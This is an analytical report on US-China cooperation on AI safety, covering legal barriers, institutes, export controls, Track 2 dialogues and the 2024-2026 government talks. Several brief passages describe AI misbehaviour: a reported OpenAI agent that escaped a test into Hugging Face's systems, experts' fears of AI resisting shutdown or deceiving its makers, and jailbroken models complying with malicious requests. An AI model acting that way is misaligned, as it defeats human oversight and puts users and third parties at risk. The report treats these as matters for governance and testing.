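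The clause also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates much of the government's AI policy. In May 2011, weeks after the clause took effect, OSTP held meetings with Chinese officials in Washington. GAO found that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on them. The Justice Department argued that Congress cannot constitutionally stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy, and no court has settled the disagreement. In July 2025 a Florida Republican introduced the *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would put the limits on NASA and OSTP into a separate law.

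No such clause covers CAISI, the State Department or the Treasury. Congress could extend the NASA clause to CAISI by adding a few words, because the same annual spending bill funds NASA and CAISI's parent, NIST. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban on Americans developing AI with Chinese organisations, but it has not become law.

A subject can also drop out of cooperation without anyone banning it. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979. American agencies have since added about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, mostly in agriculture, energy and health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The joint work helped prevent millions of birth defects and improve the seasonal flu vaccine, according to CSIS's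 *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years.

The renewed US-China science and technology agreement covers only basic research. The State Department said the agreement would not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024), from the American Institute of Physics, also says the agreement explicitly excludes these technologies. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), in China's state-run *Beijing Review*, lists AI among the excluded fields.

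Leaving AI out of the renewed US-China science agreement does not prohibit cooperation on it. Biden and Xi made their November 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons when no science agreement was in force. The omission matters more for joint technical work. Flu researchers in the two governments are covered by agreed rules on intellectual property and data and, since 2024, by a promise that neither government will arbitrarily detain the other's scientists. AI testers have none of these protections. An official could argue that testing a model is different from developing one, but the renewal also brought closer review by several American agencies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Seminal US-China science pact renewed*.

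Chinese law creates difficulties too. The English text of the revised US-China science and technology agreement makes joint activities subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese version uses a word for lower-ranking rules. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) warns that Chinese officials could use such rules to override the two governments' agreement on who owns joint inventions.

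### Whose job it is

In June 2025, Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute CAISI. He told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. It kept its work on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

That September, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models on 19 tests. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often each model repeated Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's engineers or a Chinese regulator could use the result on safeguards to fix a dangerous weakness. But Lutnick presented the findings as evidence of American dominance and grounds for avoiding foreign AI, which gave Beijing little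 reason to see CAISI as a partner.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. This narrower focus probably makes technical talks with China easier, because it leaves out the subjects on which the Communist Party is least willing to negotiate.

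In November 2024 the American and British institutes helped to launch an international network with eight other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. The network ran a pilot test with software that its British and Singaporean members had built, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. They are still developing common testing methods, so Chinese experts who join later will have to accept methods they did not help design or persuade the ten members to change them.

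China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Singer and colleagues judge that these experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

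CnAISDA runs no tests of its own, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. Another, a research centre under China's industry ministry, also works for the military industry. CAISI could find counterparts at CnAISDA who understand its work, but the association's exact relationship to the government is unclear, so they may lack the authority to commit China to anything. Sending some of them unpublished software would also require an American export licence.

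### Secrecy

In the early 1960s the United States showed the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. When China asked for help with similar devices in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, because by then explaining them would have revealed too much about warhead design. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese experts was also an obstacle.

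Tests of AI models may follow the same course. Testers use special methods to draw out a model's best performance, and the same methods can make the model more useful to its owner. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their products. RAND warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to do so. Each government will probably become more reluctant to share its tests as they improve.

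### The political cost of signing

American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s on ways to protect and account for nuclear material, and the two sides held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended soon afterwards. It served American interests, but it had become too politically dangerous to defend as a House committee under Christopher Cox investigated China's acquisition of American technology. In 1999 the committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

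Members of Congress now examine scientific cooperation in similar terms. Marco Rubio, then a senator, supported scrapping the science agreement in 2024, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted more oversight of such agreements, according to The Washington Times (2024). In April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told the State Department that the lack of central tracking of sub-agreements with China was "a direct national security vulnerability". *Comer, Timmons Further Investigate National Security Risks* reports the department's reply that it has a tracking system, but that each agency decides what to report.

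Yet Rubio became secretary of state in January 2025, and the committee still treated the agreement as in force fifteen months later. Ending an agreement with 45 years of projects under it would take effort and annoy the agencies that use it. Path dependence can therefore protect cooperation as well as controls, but a new agreement on AI would have no such history.

Individual scientists also face risks. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (May 2026), by the House Select Committee on China, lists hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have violated the Wolf Amendment because their authors worked with Chinese colleagues. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) notes that the committee focused on whether NASA's compliance system was adequate, so universities can expect closer checks. According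 to CSIS, joint American-Chinese publications began to fall in 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a series of investigations into suspected spying and theft. Xiao reports that Chinese and American AI researchers are getting fewer chances to meet, and wants venues where they can talk without fearing that their next visa will be refused.

These pressures reduce the number of people with the experience to run a joint project, but they have not stopped collaboration. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers still write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017.

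### Linkage

Beijing has several times suspended cooperation on one subject because of a dispute over another. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing broke off climate talks and cancelled several military talks. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The climate talks resumed within months, and Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons and AI only four months after the arms control talks stopped.

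In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory chips as part of a trade deal. No such demand is known in talks on AI safety. Xiao makes the milder request that Washington and Beijing avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

Events in 2026 suggest that this condition is helpful but not essential. Over the summer, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, and China's commerce ministry objected. The AI dialogue still went ahead that September, and November's chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen summit. But these meetings required little of either side. Linkage could be a more serious obstacle if Washington wanted Beijing to accept inspections or limits on its own models, because Chinese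 negotiators could then ask for chips in return.

### Safety as a means of containment

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic activity, with inspections and with penalties that no state could veto. Washington would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and rejected it.

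China's commerce ministry reacted similarly to Amodei's slowdown plan, which came with tighter chip controls. In a smaller case, Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. Eight months later BIS put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's armed forces. BIS's reasons were unrelated to the commitments, but other Chinese companies could see that signing had not earned Zhipu any goodwill. According to Xiao, one of Z.ai's freely available models helped contain an OpenAI agent that escaped during a test into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

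American officials have the opposite suspicion, that China will use cooperation to catch up. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, accusing China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models. RAND describes a subtler worry, that sharing safety measures ("seatbelts and brakes") might encourage Chinese organisations to take more risks, for example by putting AI that is somewhat safer but still unreliable into weapons. Similarly, American officials withheld permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

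### Sharing one test

Suppose the two governments want to share a test of whether an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. CAISI would supply American experts, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, would supply Chinese ones.

The two sides would first have to agree on what to measure. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared American and Chinese documents and found that Biden's 2023 order focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute instead tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass one test and fail the other. Chinese thinking was still changing, though. A standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in a February 2024 standard,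 removed them from a later draft, then covered them again in its governance framework that September.

The two governments would also need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, a risk he thought people already accepted in everyday life. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that governments have set no comparable limit for AI. They argue that AI developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and cite the race with China to justify accepting more. Khlaaf and West do not measure how much more. Without a shared limit, the two governments could agree on a model's test score and still disagree about whether its developer should release it.

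**Who may sign.** Under a 1972 law, American agencies must consult the secretary of state before signing an international agreement, and Congress receives the text afterwards. The Senate has to vote only if the agreement is a treaty. In the nearest precedent, the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum in April 2024, and their institutes later tested an OpenAI model together under it. Lutnick could sign something similar if Rubio and Trump agreed. OSTP would have to stay out or use the Wolf Amendment's exception. In China a ministry would probably have to sign, because it is unclear whether CnAISDA can act for the government.

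Published questions can be shared without an export licence. Unpublished know-how about producing dangerous pathogens needs one because it is on the Commerce Control List, and giving it to a Chinese scientist in the United States would be a deemed export. The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, so it would need a licence to receive even ordinary unpublished software. The Shanghai laboratory is easier to deal with because it is not on that list. Access to models is also unequal. CAISI can download China's leading models and test them without permission, but the best American models run only on their developers' servers. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that Washington might treat access to such a model as an export.

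**Classified tests.** In NSM-25, Biden asked for a plan for classified tests of how far AI models could contribute to chemical and biological attacks. The memorandum is no longer in force, but the reasons for secrecy remain. Government testers may draw on intelligence about real weapons programmes, and an attacker could learn from a poor result which model to use. China's legislature broadened its state secrets law in 2024, and the law might well cover the unpublished results of government tests.

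The House Oversight Committee could demand the text and the names of the participants. Moolenaar's select committee cannot write laws, but it can hold hearings and publicise what it finds. The appropriations committees have the most direct power, since they could bar CAISI from spending money on the project. Senators who want tighter chip controls could cite the project as another concession to Beijing.

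The difficulty depends on which version of the test the governments choose:

| What the two sides share | Export licence | Secrecy | Likely reaction in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that both will test for this danger | No | None | Little interest |
| A published test that each runs on its own models | No | Results may be sensitive | Questions about the benefit to the United States |
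| Unpublished questions and scoring methods | Probably, for some content or recipients | Some material may be classified | Strong opposition |
| Joint tests of each other's closed models | Probably | Company and government secrets | Attempts to cut off the money |

The second version would already be useful. Each government would know how the other was testing, and could run the same questions on any Chinese or American model that is free to download. It would have to rely on the other's claims about closed models. A published test also loses value over time, because developers can train on the questions.

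### What might get through

Several groups of researchers have tried to identify work that rivals could share at low risk. Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly at Western universities and policy institutes, asked four questions about each kind of safety research. Could it push forward the most advanced AI in general? Could it help a rival to catch up? Could it expose other secrets? Could a partner use it to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software? They applied these questions to four areas:

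- Verification research develops ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. They judged this one of the two easier areas, because the partners can restrict themselves to confirming what a developer has already stated. A partner could hide a back door in the tools, but publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk.
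- Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting model weights. This was the other easier area, since experts would mostly be writing down what both sides already know.
- Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, carries more risk because a partner could use it for other purposes.
- Evaluations are also riskier, for the reasons that apply to the biological test. The researchers point out that jointly writing sets of test questions seems fairly safe, and that early experiments suggest testers can keep their questions private while running them on someone else's model.

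These are the researchers' own judgments rather than measurements. They did not compare the benefits of each area or ask whether politicians would accept it. Verification research does well in their analysis even though verified limits are the hardest step of cooperation to reach. Both can be true because scientists can develop a method for checking chips years before any government agrees to let inspectors use it.

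Siddiqui and colleagues, who share one lead researcher with the first group, looked for topics on which the two countries already think alike. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, and marked 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They then graded the overlap for each topic as strong, moderate or weak:

| Topic | Strong overlap | Moderate overlap | Weak overlap |
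|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; unexplained decisions; dangerous abilities; poor cybersecurity | Privacy |
| Policies | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; labelling AI content | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; trial schemes |

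They recommend official talks on dangerous abilities and on keeping advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, even though the overlap there is only moderate. For ordinary product safety, they prefer international standards bodies, where American and Chinese companies both have a commercial reason to agree. They leave newer ideas, such as thresholds based on computing power, to unofficial "Track 2" talks.

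Their American evidence is badly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's revoked 2023 order. The same word can also mean different things, as Guo and Zhang found for "safety". The finding about dangerous abilities is probably the most durable, because the Trump administration kept testing for biological and cyber risks after it dropped most of Biden's other priorities.

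RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues about any technical cooperation. Its researchers point out that training a model on human ratings can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology equally well, and that research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. Even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. They therefore recommend limiting cooperation to risk management, incident reporting and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn more from that exchange than they gave away.

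Both groups favour common procedures, and incident reporting is the clearest example. Xiao, writing from Beijing, also suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. These steps require no licence, classified material or new law. They could begin with a phone number and an agreed list of what counts as an incident, although China's rule on software flaws would still need an exception.

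## What came of US-China talks on AI before 2026?

American and Chinese experts have been comparing definitions since 2019. That July, researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The two institutions held the first round in October and had held 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These are Track 2 talks, so the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

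Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, explained the motive in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025). He feared that two powers building up military AI without any channel between them could misread each other and end up in a war that neither wanted. Some participants were close to their governments. Colin Kahl led the American side after leaving the Pentagon. The Chinese members named in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* on the talks (2024) include two retired senior colonels, and the list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

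The main product is a set of glossaries. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and by early 2023 they had worked out joint interpretations of 25. They discussed the first six in Munich in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and published a glossary that August. A year after the Munich session, they moved on to AI risks and put forward 20 terms. Each side wrote its own definition of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings calls the results "parallel glossaries" in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*. Negotiators can use them to see where the two sides differ, but neither side has adopted the other's meaning.

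A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists rather than security specialists. Those who signed its statements include Andrew Yao, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montréal (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In 2023 the scientists asked governments to define red lines and to require the shutdown of any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They also wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

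Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

Neither government adopted the list. A few weeks earlier, a Chinese standards committee had told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. The committee and the scientists probably drew on the same research. On the five-step scale, the red lines are more precise than most stated principles, but only individuals have agreed to them.

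### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to set up government talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The two delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and each government published its own account. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its account on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. The agendas in the table come from a White House announcement and Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), both issued just before the meeting.

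| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Announced agenda | How each government understands and handles the risks of advanced AI | Technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" |
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
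| Other officials from | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, NDRC, Cyberspace Administration, the Party's foreign affairs office |
| Positions | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy; build a global consensus on that basis | AI must be beneficial, safe and fair; the United Nations should lead on governance |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

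Both governments called the discussion constructive. Watson did not explain what misuse the Americans meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, American officials told reporters before the Geneva meeting that they would not discuss technical collaboration or negotiate over technology protection. One of them still argued that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer". Nuclear decisions probably did not come up either, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry among the participants.

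Geneva therefore got no further than talks, the first step of the scale. Explanations differ. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, blames a mismatch between the American technical experts, sent to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the diplomats had not settled the agenda in advance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that diplomatic generalists ran the channel on both sides, and that neither government had an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

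Singer and Asia Society contradict each other about the American delegation, and a list of departments doesn't show who in the room understood the technology. On the Chinese side, Singer's description fits Yang better than the officials who came with him, since three of their agencies regulate or fund AI. But the choice of leader suggests how Beijing saw the meeting. Geopolitechs pointed out that China had put its North America department in charge instead of its arms control department, and suggested that Beijing was treating AI governance as part of the dispute over chips.

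Singer also writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal that would have eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Neither government's account of Geneva mentions such a proposal. If Beijing did make one, both sides already knew at their first meeting that the controls limited what they could offer each other.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, views the meeting more favorably. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but maintains that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. Neither government has published a list of those areas.

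The second round never happened. Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, near Beijing in late August 2024, and they agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Neither side set a date, and neither is known to have publicly explained why the talks did not take place. The American election, then ten weeks away, may have been one reason. Beijing may also have seen little point in a second meeting if chips were still not up for discussion.

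### How much the experts already agreed on

A lack of common ground about the dangers does not seem to have been the main problem. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from scientists, company leaders and officials in both countries. To find Chinese statements, they searched for the term for artificial general intelligence, then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin translated the statements that had no English version.

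Experts in both countries worried that AI could improve itself very quickly, escape human control or resist being shut off. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes.

The two countries also differed on AI risks and international rules. Chinese standards treat content that "violates core Socialist values" as a main security risk, and tell companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. On international rules, Beijing wanted a new institution under the United Nations and equal access to AI for all countries. A US Senate bill from the same period would have directed American officials to build coalitions with "like-minded countries". The delegations in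 Geneva disagreed in much the same way.

The method cannot show how common any of these opinions were, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and set aside arguments about how likely those risks are. They also compared different kinds of speakers, since much of the American material comes from members of Congress or from testimony to them, and much of the Chinese material comes from professors. So the study is good evidence that a Chinese and an American scientist could have had a useful conversation about loss of control in 2024, but weaker evidence of what Yang and Chhabra could have agreed on.

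The two governments did endorse common language in larger groups. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, two weeks before Woodside, along with 27 other signatories. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. These texts state broad principles, so they belong on the second step.

### The nuclear statement

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They did not sign a document, but each government included the sentence in its own account of the meeting. The White House also recorded that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left this out of *President Xi Jinping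 Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but its spokesperson included it a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

The sentence took more than a year to negotiate, by Sullivan's later account. He had announced in June 2023 that Washington would seek a global accord on the subject, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Beijing had not accepted the principle by the Woodside summit that November, and in September 2024 it declined to endorse a document with similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, Sullivan wrote, and Russia had opposed such language in international bodies, so China had to contradict Moscow publicly to agree.

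Agreement was easier to reach in Lima than in Geneva. The two sides had one sentence to settle instead of an open agenda, and they settled it before the presidents met. The sentence required no exchange of technology or information, and neither military had to change anything it was known to be doing. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

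Export controls did not prevent the statement, although both sides brought them up. Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning tight controls on a few technologies, and Biden defended it. Neither government withdrew the statement when they imposed new restrictions on chips and gallium that December. The two countries could therefore agree on at least a stated safety principle in the same meeting where they disagreed about chips.

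Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua group have claimed some of the credit. Kahl said in January 2025 that they had identified human control of nuclear launch decisions as common ground, and was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. But Schmidt's commission had already recommended in 2021 that Washington seek this commitment from Beijing, so the American government did not need the dialogue to come up with the idea. The talks may have helped more on the Chinese side, by making the principle familiar to experts whom officials consult, but neither government has published anything that shows this. R. David Edelman, a former American official in the group, makes the more modest claim that Track 2 offers governments ideas they can take up or drop with "total deniability". Because governments can deny using these ideas, the influence of Track 2 is very hard to trace.

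What the two presidents meant by "human control" is unclear. Suppose warning software reports incoming missiles, a second program recommends a response, and an officer has three minutes to approve it. A human would make the decision, but based on evidence that only machines had examined. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the 2026 collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that the two sides examine the process step by step to find red lines both could accept.

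Nobody can check compliance either. Sullivan says inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which give off detectable signatures, but would struggle to find out everything an algorithm can do. The statement is therefore at the second step of the scale, with no mechanism to move it higher. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry it out, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

### 2025 without official AI talks

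The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration, and so did the State Department post that Center had held, according to Asia Society. The renewed science agreement left AI out, so it did not provide another channel for talks on the subject. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and against partnering with authoritarian governments. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In its Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the AI cooperation organisation that Beijing launched the following year.

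Officials of the two countries had many opportunities to talk. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held trade negotiations in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October, discussing tariffs, rare earths and chip controls. After Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan, South Korea, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Sun. The White House's summary of the deal covered rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans but did not mention AI talks, and none took place for the rest of the year.

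The chip controls alone cannot explain this gap, because they were in force both when the delegations met in Geneva in 2024 and when the two governments resumed AI talks in 2026. The new administration's lack of interest fits the timing better, although Biden's officials also did not arrange a second round in the five months after August 2024.

The dialogue's weak institutional support probably mattered too. It depended on a promise between two presidents, one of whom had left office by 2025, and on a few officials who left with him, so it could end without anyone deciding to abolish it. The export controls had a statute, a budget and several hundred staff behind them by then.

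The unofficial talks continued. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich in February 2025, less than a month after Trump's inauguration, and held two more rounds by June 2026. Xiao, who has taken part since 2019, said in January 2025 that the group had built understanding and trust among its members, but that US-China tension had limited what it could achieve. Official contact on AI resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

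## What came of the US-China talks of 2026?

Alarm about one American model helped bring the two governments back to official talks on AI. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing officials, that worry about Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before Trump's May visit to Beijing. A senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China on other subjects. Someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue recalled that the team had seemed uninterested, but said this had changed within a few weeks.

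Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to open a government dialogue. Bessent said there that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed instead that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Each public could therefore believe that the other side had entered the talks out of weakness.

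The talks and the restrictions then ran in parallel:

| 2026 | Talks | Restrictions and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a dialogue | |
| May 31 | | BIS reaffirms licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| Summer | The two sides prepare a September meeting | Bessent floats sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry objects |
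| September 20 | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York | |
| September 23–25 | Xi visits Washington | |
| September 26 | Both governments publish texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | |
| October 22 | | The Treasury proposes a much wider ban on investment in Chinese AI |
| November 5 | | Commerce extends its suspension of the affiliates rule, a concession to Beijing |
| November 10 | Bessent says work on the channel has begun | |
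| November 16 | | Commerce issues its rule on remote use of AI chips |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The main licence requirements of the chip rule take effect |

The American restrictions also include an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies and a November pact among ten countries on AI supply chains.

### The quarrel over copying

The sharpest dispute of the summer was about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In its February complaint, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation official in April, and Bessent threatened sanctions in the summer.

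American officials regard distillation as theft, because it gives a rival the results of research it did not pay for. The copied model may also lack the original's safeguards. But a company that collects a model's answers through customer accounts never obtains the weights, and it breaks the supplier's terms of use more clearly than it breaks any law.

It is hard to tell how much of China's progress came from copying. If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Good answers matter most late in training, when developers teach a model to work through problems, so a small amount can help a lot. But a company still needs its own chips and engineers for the earlier stages.

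Defences against distillation could hinder safety work. A Chinese tester who asked a model 10,000 questions, repeating each one fifteen times because its answers vary, would generate 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A company that blocks heavy automated use from China would probably block the tester too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue needs to address, along with open models and chip controls.

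The DeepSeek order matters less for the talks. NASA and the Commerce Department had already restricted DeepSeek on their own devices in early 2025, and governments often keep rivals' software off official computers. But CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it would need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models.

### New York, September 20

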